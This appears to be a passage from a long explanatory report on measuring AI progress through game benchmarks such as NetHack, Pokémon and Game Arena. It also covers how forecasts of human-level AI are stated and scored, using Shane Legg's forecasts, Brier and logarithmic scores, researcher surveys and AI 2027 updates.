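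### NetHack with better tools

BALROG scores a NetHack run by the percentage of human games that ended in victory after reaching the same depth or experience level. The best model of 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57%. This measure may overrate an agent that runs downstairs as fast as it can, because the people who got that deep were usually strong enough to survive there.

The choice of commands greatly affects a model's score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) compared single moves with code-based skills, which bundle many moves into one command. GPT-5 averaged 1.78% with single moves and 4.64% with skills. It reached the second level of the dungeon in 34% of games with single moves and 94% with skills, and the cost per game fell from about $50 to $6. The low score with single moves therefore reflected the difficulty of steering as well as poor strategy.

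Memory helps too. BALROG's standard agent receives only the last 16 observations, while a NetHack game can last more than 10,000 moves. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, gave coding agents a log of every observation and action, which the agents could search with programs. Each agent played five games in a row and kept its log between them. The same agents scored up to 2.2 times as high with the log as without it.

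The best game with the log scored 25.7% in a single run and 40.8% within a series of five, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published game. These are the best individual games, so they aren't comparable with the averages for o1-preview and GPT-5. The five games in a series used the same random seed, which apparently means the same dungeon. Information saved from earlier games, such as where the stairs are, would help an agent in that dungeon but may not help it in a new one.

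### Pokémon and the amount of help

The best-known long runs are in *Pokémon*, a role-playing game that takes a person a few dozen hours to finish. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten three of the eight gym leaders in *Pokémon Red*. The model received images of the screen, kept notes and used simple commands to press buttons. That May, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, and in August GPT-5 finished *Pokémon Red* in about a third as many steps as OpenAI's earlier model o3.

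Gemini and GPT-5 had more help than Claude, so these results don't show that they were better players. Joel Zhang, an engineer from outside Google, ran the Gemini attempt. His harness read the game's memory and turned it into a text map of the places the model had explored. Gemini could also call on copies of itself that had special instructions for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. Google acknowledged in its report on the model that Gemini struggled to use the raw pixels of the Game Boy screen. The GPT-5 harness also supplied information from the game's memory.

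*Pokémon* is slow and turn-based, so pausing it makes viewers wait but makes the game only slightly easier. Finishing the game shows that a model can pursue a goal over thousands of actions. It is weaker evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar game, since the internet is full of *Pokémon* guides and the models had surely read many of them.

A better comparison would give every model the same help and then vary it. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) does this with six well-known games. Its harness has separate modules for perception, memory and reasoning, each of which testers can switch on or off. If a model improves sharply when given a description of the screen, it probably had trouble reading the image.

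### Matches between models

Google DeepMind and Kaggle avoid the question of a human baseline by having models play each other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced their Game Arena in August 2025 with a knockout chess exhibition between eight models. The lasting ranking comes from matches in which every model plays every other. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the addition of poker and Werewolf, a party game in which players must work out who is lying.

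This kind of contest can't saturate in the usual way, because the opponents improve along with the player. For the same reason, a ranking doesn't measure how close any model is to human skill. All the models could be weak at poker and there could still be a clear winner. All three games are also old and well documented, so the arena tests skill at known games more than the ability to learn new ones.

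### Improvement with practice

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tests whether models improve at a game by playing it repeatedly, as people usually do. The models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game, and can try to learn from their mistakes. As of July 2026, Epoch AI had found little evidence that they did.

The result seems to conflict with the NetHack experiment, where keeping a log across games helped. Both results could hold if models are better at looking up facts about a particular dungeon than at drawing general lessons from a defeat. The board-game test also covers only the first five days of a 20- to 25-day campaign, so some lessons have less time to help.

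In July and August 2026, Epoch AI had 15 people play and learn the same version of the game. Its staff recruited them from their personal and professional networks, and the players' previous experience varied, so they are not a sample of typical adults. But comparing how much people and models improve from one playthrough to the next comes closer to measuring learning than AI GameStore's single two-minute attempt does.

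## How a researcher's probability forecast is stated and scored

Test scores measure what a system can do now. A researcher who forecasts when human-level AI might arrive has to give dates, ideally with probabilities. The form of the forecast determines how informative it is and whether anyone can score it later.

### From a single date to a distribution

The simplest forecast is a single date. Legg wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He could have meant the likeliest year (the mode), the year by which he thought the chance was 50% (the median), or the average year weighted by probability (the mean). When he worked out his beliefs more carefully in 2009, his mode was still about 2025 but his mean was 2028, because he gave some probability to the 2030s. Readers also can't tell from a single date how surprised the forecaster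 would be if the event came 20 years later.

A probability by a date, such as "50% by 2028", shows how confident the forecaster is about that date but not what they expect if human-level AI hasn't arrived by then. Two people could state this same forecast even if one expects human-level AI by 2035 at the latest and the other thinks it will take centuries if it doesn't come by 2028. "By 2028" is also ambiguous, since it could mean by the first or the last day of the year.

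Dates for 10%, 50% and 90% show the spread, but not what happens in the last 10%. That part can be very long. One contributor to *Forecasting thread AI timelines* counted 64 years of AI research since the Dartmouth conference of 1956 and gave 21.3, 64 and 192 more years for 25%, 50% and 75%. These figures fit the assumption that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the whole wait. The chance that at most $x$ years remain is then

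$$P(\text{remaining} \le x) = \frac{x}{64 + x}$$

This leaves an 11% chance of waiting more than 500 years, close to the 10% that the contributor considered right. Assuming that current machine learning can scale up to AGI, the same person gave a 50% range of 2028 to 2045, so a forecast reported without its conditions can mislead readers by decades.

A full distribution gives a probability for every range of dates. But the forecaster has to choose its shape, and that shape determines probabilities the forecaster may never have thought about.

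### Legg's two forecasts of 2011

In the 2011 interview, Kruel asked Legg for the years by which he gave human-level AI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, assuming no wars or disasters and favourable political and economic development. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. On his blog that December, he gave a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming nothing like a nuclear war happened. Both forecasts centre on about 2028, so they seem to express the same belief.

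A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows the usual bell curve. This shape suits waiting times because they can't be negative and can be very long. A wait of at least twice the median is as likely as a wait of at most half the median.

Let $T$ be the number of years until human-level AI, and let $\ln T$ have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$\text{mode} = e^{\mu - \sigma^2}, \qquad \text{median} = e^{\mu}, \qquad \text{mean} = e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$$

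Legg did not say from what year the wait should count. If the clock starts in 2011, the mode is 14 years away and the mean is 17. Dividing the mean by the mode eliminates $\mu$:

$$\frac{17}{14} = e^{3\sigma^2/2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma^2 = \tfrac{2}{3}\ln\frac{17}{14} \approx 0.129, \qquad \sigma \approx 0.36$$

The median wait is $17 \times e^{-0.129/2} \approx 15.9$ years, which gives a date of about 2027. On a bell curve, the 10% and 90% points lie 1.28 standard deviations either side of the middle, so

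$$T_{10\%} \approx 15.9 \times e^{-1.28 \times 0.36} \approx 10, \qquad T_{90\%} \approx 15.9 \times e^{1.28 \times 0.36} \approx 25$$

| | Interview | Log-normal from 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% point | 2018 | 2021 |
| 50% point | 2028 | 2027 |
| 90% point | 2050 | 2036 |
| Chance by 2018 | 10% | About 1% |
| Chance of arrival after 2050 | 10% | About 0.6% |

The interview and blog forecasts have nearly the same median but different tails. The probability of a late arrival was more than 15 times as high in the interview as on the blog.

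The interview dates are also close to a log-normal, but a wider one. They imply waits of 7, 17 and 39 years, and the second and third are each roughly 2.3 or 2.4 times the one before. A log-normal fitted to these waits has a $\sigma$ of about 0.67, a mode of about 2022 and a mean of about 2032. If Legg had derived his blog forecast from his interview answers, he would have published those years instead of 2025 and 2028.

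The choice of starting year explains only part of the gap. Starting in 1999 puts the 10% point at about 2019 and the 90% point at about 2039. Starting in 1956 moves the 90% point to 2044, still short of 2050, and the 10% point to 2013, five years before the interview.

Legg may have given more thought to one set of numbers than the other. The mean and mode on the blog date from 2009, when he also gave a 90% range of 2018 to 2036. A log-normal distribution starting in 2009 with the same mean and mode gives a 90% range of about 2019 to 2040, so even then his parameters only roughly described his beliefs. Commenting on the 2009 post, Carl Shulman objected that such a narrow range required a good explanation of why other well-informed people disagreed. Legg replied that the very few people he knew who followed the same areas had similar estimates, but admitted that they were quite likely a biased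 sample.

If Legg had written only that human-level AI would probably arrive in the late 2020s but might take much longer, nobody could have found this inconsistency, because both of his forecasts fit that statement.

### What Legg has forecast since

In October 2023, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Shane Legg about his old prediction in the episode *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. Legg traced it to reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* around 2001. He had expected computing power and data to grow exponentially, making it worthwhile to find algorithms that could use them. He thought it should become possible during the 2020s to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He now gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. He also predicted that someone would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, and said he would reply that he had given only a 50% chance.

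By then he defined AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, and possibly more. He had moved away from his universal intelligence formula because its weights depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language or machine. He now considered human intelligence in a human-like environment the natural reference point.

He repeated the forecast at a technology festival in March 2024, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024), but added that practical deployment was decades away because costs had to fall and robotics had to mature. His 50% is therefore the probability that AGI will exist by the forecast date, and a forecast of its effects on employment would need later dates.

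Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) introduced two levels of AGI. "Minimal AGI" can do at least the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, and Legg still gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. "Full AGI" can do everything human minds can achieve, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

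The definition is almost the same as in 2023, although the word "minimal" may suggest a lower standard. Comparing the forecast with the one from 2009 is harder, because the 2009 post did not define "roughly human level AGI". Legg treats the old and new forecasts as the same, but a reader who took the old phrase to mean full AGI would conclude that his predicted date is now several years later.

In September 2026 Legg was still "comfortable" with a 50% probability of minimal AGI by 2028 and thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that he moved his timeline forward two months later, during a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics. Inc. Russia reported that he raised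 his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, but did not specify which level of AGI.

This moves the odds from 1:1 to about 1.9:1, which is the right response to evidence that is nearly twice as likely if AGI arrives by 2028 as if it does not.

Legg's forecast had arguably been rising before November, even though the number stayed the same. As a fixed deadline approaches and the event doesn't happen, its probability should fall unless there is other evidence that it is near. Given no AGI by October 2023, the log-normal from 2011 implies about a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, which matches what Legg told Patel. If there is still no AGI by December 2025, that chance falls to about 36%, and if there is none by September 2026, to about 29%. To remain at 50%, Legg must have seen progress as faster than he had expected in 2011. The wider interview forecast would have implied only about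 30% as early as 2023.

### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities suggest. Out of 100 events that someone gives a 70% chance, about 70 should happen. Luck affects the count, so anything from about 61 to 79 would be unsurprising. With only ten such events, anywhere from five to nine could easily happen, so the record would be weak evidence of how well calibrated the forecaster is.

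Good calibration does not require much knowledge. Suppose five out of ten milestones happen by their deadlines. Anna gives each milestone 50% and is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which milestones are more likely to happen. Ben gives 90% to the five that happen and 10% to the five that don't. His forecasts are much more useful, even though he was slightly underconfident, since all of his 90% events happened. A scoring rule should give Ben the better score.

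### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast that comes true scores $(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$, and one that fails scores $(0.8 - 0)^2 = 0.64$. Anna's average over the ten milestones is 0.25 and Ben's is 0.01.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is $q$ but states $p$. The expected score is

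$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster's choice of $p$ affects only the first term, which is smallest when $p = q$. If a forecaster believes the probability is 80%, stating 80% gives an expected score of $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$. Stating either 100% or 60% raises it to 0.20.

The score would lose this property without the square. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.32 for stating 80% and only 0.20 for claiming certainty, so participants in a contest with that rule would learn to exaggerate their confidence.

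### The logarithmic score

Another proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes:

| Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Happens | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 80% | Does not happen | 0.64 | 1.61 |
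| 99% | Does not happen | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | Does not happen | 0.998 | 6.91 |

The last two forecasts get nearly the same Brier score, although the second forecaster gave the actual outcome only a tenth of the probability that the first did. With the logarithmic score, a forecaster who claims 100% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, which later successes can't offset. The logarithmic score suits questions about rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters, but one careless answer can dominate a forecaster's record.

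The logarithmic score, where lower is better, also works for full probability distributions. Legg's blog forecast gives human-level AI a probability of about 6.4% of arriving in 2028, and the wider curve through his interview dates gives about 3.5%. If it does arrive that year, the blog forecast scores better, at 2.7 against 3.4. For 2045, the blog forecast gives about 0.35% and the interview curve about 1.0%, so if it arrives then, the interview curve scores better, at 4.6 against 5.6.

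### Why one forecast is not enough

Legg's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 will get a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives by then. His revised forecast of 65% will get 0.12 if AGI arrives in time and 0.42 if it doesn't. Either result would reveal little about his judgement, because forecasts made at 65% should fail about one time in three.

The earlier dates don't help much either. The interview forecast gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, and the log-normal gave it 1%. It did not arrive by then, so the forecasts score 0.01 and 0.0001, a tiny difference. The interview's last date is still more than 20 years away.

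The worse forecaster can get the better score on a single question. Suppose a certain type of milestone happens 70% of the time, and Clara forecasts 70% for each one while Dev forecasts 95%. On a single question, Dev gets the better Brier score if the milestone happens, so he has a 70% chance of beating Clara. On ten independent questions, he beats her only if at least nine milestones happen, and his chance drops to about 15%. On 50 questions, it is about 2%.

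Researchers can build a record this long only by forecasting nearer milestones, such as a particular score on a named benchmark by the end of next year. The questions also have to be different enough from one another, because if a single advance in training methods lifts ten benchmarks, a forecaster who failed to expect it will be wrong ten times for one reason. A good record over one or two years is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting 20 years ahead.

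### Writing a question that someone can settle

A forecast can be scored only if people agree on the outcome, and vague wording can prevent agreement even after the deadline. Suppose someone had given an 80% chance that a machine would meet Legg's milestone, with its "really wide range of games", by the end of September 2026. One judge might accept GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 as meeting it. Another might object that the benchmark's games are too alike, that the model received them as text, and that nobody measured transfer. The same forecast would score 0.04 with the first judge and 0.64 with the second.

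A usable version of the milestone would need rules such as these:

- **Games:** An independent group draws 50 games at random from several genres, after the developer has submitted the system.
- **Input:** The system receives only the picture and sound, in real time, and controls the game with ordinary buttons.
- **Practice:** It gets two hours per game and starts every game with the same weights.
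- **Human baseline:** On at least 40 games, it beats the median of 100 adults who are new to the game and have had the same two hours.
- **Transfer:** Its average score during practice is at least 25% higher than that of a copy with no earlier game training.
- **Deadline and evidence:** The group publishes the results by 31 December 2028.

The thresholds are arbitrary, and Legg might reject all of them. But two people who disagree about his sentence could still agree on whether a system had met these conditions.

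The rules also need to cover what happens if nobody runs the test. If that counts as a failure, forecasters must estimate whether anyone will pay for 100 players as well as whether the technology will work. Voiding the question removes that problem, but developers could then avoid a bad result by not submitting their systems. The same choice arises for the question Kruel actually asked, about human-level AI within five years of a milestone. That forecast can be scored only if the milestone happens first.

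In the Google DeepMind podcast, Legg proposed a procedure of this kind for minimal AGI. The system is first given perhaps thousands of cognitive tasks for which testers know typical human performance. If it fails any of them, it isn't AGI. If it passes them all, a team spends a month or two looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't, and may look inside the system. If the team finds no such task, Legg would accept that for practical purposes AGI has arrived.

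This is much easier to settle than "roughly human level", and the search guards against systems that have only practised the standard tasks. A forecaster would still need to know who chooses the tasks and the team, how long the search lasts and what "typically" means. If a task counts once half of adults can do it, passing the test requires more than a typical person can do, as with Burnell and colleagues' above-median standard. Raising the threshold to 95% of adults would make the list much shorter and the date probably earlier.

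## How researchers' forecasts have turned out

Most forecasts of human-level AI cannot be scored yet because their dates are still in the future. But some early dates have passed, and researchers have also forecast nearer events, such as benchmark scores and wins at particular games.

### Published dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 95 published predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. Some gave a range of years and others gave a year with a 50% chance, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of any range.

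Gaps of 50 years between experts' predictions were common. Even so, 34% of the 62 predictions labelled as expert placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 39% of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had shown no advantage.

That conclusion rests on a spreadsheet error, according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The column they read as "is this person an expert?" actually recorded how the person had reached the prediction. Someone who gave an expert's intuition counted as an expert, while an AI researcher who built a model did not. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec appeared in both groups. Armstrong later sorted the predictions by who had made them:

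| Group | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, but the table can't show which is right. People who think AGI is close have more reason to work on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that this selection makes the median date about two decades earlier. It also estimates that the median moves earlier by less than another decade because people who expect AGI early are more likely to publish their predictions. A survey from the 1970s supports this second point. The few well-known public predictions made before 1980 were too early, but most of the computer scientists in the survey thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

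Armstrong and Sotala also argue, without relying on the spreadsheet, that experts tend to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and that someone who predicts AGI in 30 years gets no such feedback. Studies of other fields have also found that simple models often beat expert judgement. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, reached similar conclusions from case studies and recommended more uncertainty in every kind of AI prediction.

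### What surveys of AI researchers found

Surveys can include forecasts from people who would never have published one. Müller and Bostrom (2025) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which first appeared in 2016. They asked when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

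In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues set a higher standard by requiring that unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In 2016 they invited everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before to take a survey, and 352 people, or 21%, replied. Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

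They and others at AI Impacts have repeated the survey three times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 results, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, describes the latest round:

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for all tasks | Years away | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
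| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The wait that researchers forecast for machines that can do all tasks shrank by 27 years between the first survey and the last, although only eight years had passed. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT.

Some of the movement could come from changes in who answered, as the organisers expanded the survey from two publication venues to six. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia put a 50% chance of human-level AI 30 years away, while those who had studied in North America put it 74 years away. A survey with a larger share of respondents who had studied in Asia could therefore produce an earlier date even if nobody had changed their mind. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference to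 the forecasts.

The latest round had a response rate of only 10%. Its organisers think it probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these venues. They released the results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers, so the 2042 date does not reflect events in 2025 or 2026.

A smaller poll suggests that opinion has moved further since then. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as systems that match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about 22% said AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. The sample is small and the standard is lower than "every task", so these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

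### The framing effect

In every survey, researchers as a group expected the automation of all occupations (the last column of the table) at least 56 years later than the automation of all tasks (the third column). An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. A group with consistent beliefs would therefore expect all occupations to be automated at the same time as all tasks, or sooner.

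Different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to contradict themselves. But random assignment should give both groups similar beliefs, so the wording must account for most of the gap. Even more strangely, respondents in the 2016 survey who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, but expected the automation of AI research, their own occupation, to take 109 years.

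The gap may exist because "all occupations" makes people think of jobs that society would not hand over to machines, such as sitting on a jury. The organisers try to prevent this by telling respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it. They say it is still unclear why the gap is so large.

The definitions are also easy to confuse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey but uses Müller and Bostrom's definition for the question about all tasks. Its readers would think researchers gave 2047 as the date for a machine as good as a typical worker, when that date was for a machine better than every worker.

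A second framing effect comes from asking for dates or for probabilities. According to AI Impacts, half the participants in the 2023 survey gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines doing all tasks. The other half gave the probability that this would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both sets of answers are points on the same probability curve, so the form shouldn't matter. But in 2016, people who gave dates expected a wait about 29% shorter (for example, 32 years instead of 45) than people who gave probabilities, after Grace and colleagues allowed for region, seniority and other differences.

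Nobody knows which form produces more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues average the two. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the questions about tasks and occupations and reporting a range, which runs from a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. A range is much harder to mistake for a precise prediction than a single year such as 2047.

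### Five game milestones from 2016

Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones. At least 24 people answered each question. Five of the milestones concern the kinds of games that researchers have used as intermediate tests:

| Milestone | 50% date | Closest result | Has anyone met the exact wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of *Angry Birds* better than the best human players | 2019 | People were apparently still winning contests against programs in the late 2010s | No published case |
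| Beat the best *StarCraft II* players at least half the time | 2022 | AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players in 2019 | Not in a formal match |
| Beat human novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | About 2023 | EfficientZero V2 beat a tester on 15 of 26 games after 111 minutes | Nobody seems to have run the test |
| Beat professional testers on all Atari games | About 2025 | Agent57 passed the human baseline on 57 games in 2020 | Only for those 57 games |
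| Play a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a novice after less than 10 minutes | About 2028 | GPT-5.2 averaged 8.5% of the human median on 100 simple games after two minutes | No, but the date has not passed |

The forecast date for *Angry Birds* was probably too early. The game is harder than it looks because a player has to predict how a tower of blocks will fall and gets few chances to experiment. The models that Ying and colleagues tested in late 2025 still made basic mistakes in a remake of the game.

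In *StarCraft II*, a war game in which players manage an economy and an army in real time, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals in January 2019. It later reached the top league on the game's public server, three years before the forecast date. But DeepMind never arranged a formal series against the best players, which the question requires. AlphaStar also received data about the units in view, so its success is weak evidence about learning from raw perception.

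On a lenient reading, Agent57 met the milestone for all Atari games nearly five years early. The result is less clear on a strict reading, because companies released several hundred games for the console and the baseline came largely from one tester. Nobody has compared an agent with professional testers on the full set.

The 20-minute question is the hardest to settle from existing results. Twenty minutes is 18,000 decisions at the usual rate, less than a fifth of what an agent gets in Atari 100k. But the comparison is with novices, who should be easier to beat than the professional tester. Atari 100k also leaves out some of the hardest games, and EMPA, which learned simple games within minutes, did not take the screen image as input. Researchers could easily settle the question by stopping an existing agent after 20 minutes of play and comparing its scores with those of beginners.

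The question about a random computer game comes closest to Legg's milestone because it requires a wide range of games and lets the system train on others first. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can work out unfamiliar puzzle games in one format. But a random computer game might require fast reactions, follow a long story or take place in a three-dimensional world, and nobody seems to have published results for the latest models on such a broad sample.

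Taken literally, none of the five milestones has a clear demonstration. Read generously, two arrived early and at least one was late.

Outside games, the errors on the 2016 list were sometimes much larger. The researchers expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, around 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human scored 90. The problems had been public for a year, so this is not the same as winning the contest, but the forecast was probably more than 20 years too late. The researchers also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee by about 2022, but robots that year were far slower.

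### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Benchmarks avoid much of this arguing over wording. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
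| Something-Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Three of the four scores were higher than forecast, and the MATH score was nearly four times the forecast. Two results fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had thought 90% likely to contain them. The forecasters were still more accurate than Steinhardt, who had expected less progress than they did and suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher expected even less.

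The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, compared AI experts with practised forecasters more directly in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were specialists and "superforecasters". The institute mainly uses that word for people who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a large forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

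The two groups' estimates of existential risk differed by roughly a factor of ten, as Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes. Nobody can score that disagreement for decades. The tournament also included some short-term questions about AI, and in September 2025 the institute published the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

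| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. On the logarithmic score, where lower is better, the experts averaged about 1.55 and the superforecasters about 2.60. This means the experts typically gave the actual outcome nearly three times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

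These results favour the AI experts, while Steinhardt's favour the professional forecasters. Neither is strong evidence about the groups in general. All four questions in the tournament depended heavily on how quickly language models improved, so together they provide little more evidence than one question would. Steinhardt compared the forecasters with only one researcher and could only guess about the rest.

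The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, regularly questions AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The panel's median expert predicted that the best score in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating benchmark progress.

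Experts and superforecasters give similar dates for AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if AGI arrives before 2100. To count as AGI, a system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. If the forecasters, who recently underestimated benchmark scores, are wrong about AGI for the same reason, 2050 is too late. But they may have good reasons to think that most of the work needed to reach AGI remains even when benchmark scores are high.

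The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert on the panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the question had asked what share of the panel would later say that events most resembled the rapid scenario. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*.

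Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecasts in a 2025 survey were mostly accurate for five tests related to AI research, whereas some other groups have underestimated progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI describes the participants, a little loosely, as junior AI professionals who expect machines to outdo people at everything by 2040. They expected faster progress than the typical researcher does, and they were forecasting only a year ahead.

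### AI 2027 and the Metaculus medians

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might overtake people in 2027. It included enough dated details for the group to compare it with events. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the group estimated progress at about two-thirds of the pace in the scenario and now expected AGI between 2029 and 2032.

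They had already moved their dates two months earlier. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, Isshiki describes their December 2025 model, which gave representative dates of May 2031 for an AI that could do nearly all software development by itself and July 2034 for superintelligence. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, in August 2026.

The forecasts changed sharply in November. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. All the forecasters in the group now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately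 slows development. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human team and no AI.

METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so the five-month lead is very uncertain. The lead also covers only one quantity in a scenario that made many other predictions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of the people now changing their forecast dates should have done so months earlier.

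Within a year, the same group moved its dates about four years later and then back again. A reader would have judged the scenario too early in February, but its forecast for the pace of AI-driven research slightly late in November. Neither judgment is final, because the central prediction is about 2027.

On Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, the dates have mostly moved earlier. The median for a "weakly general" AI fell from the early 2040s to the late 2020s during 2022, and it was still 2028 in the summer of 2026. To meet the question's criteria, a single system has to pass several intermediate tests. One is to explore all the rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, using only the screen image, after less than 100 hours of play. An advance in language models can therefore leave the date unchanged if forecasters don't expect the resulting systems to attempt the game.

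### Which way the errors run

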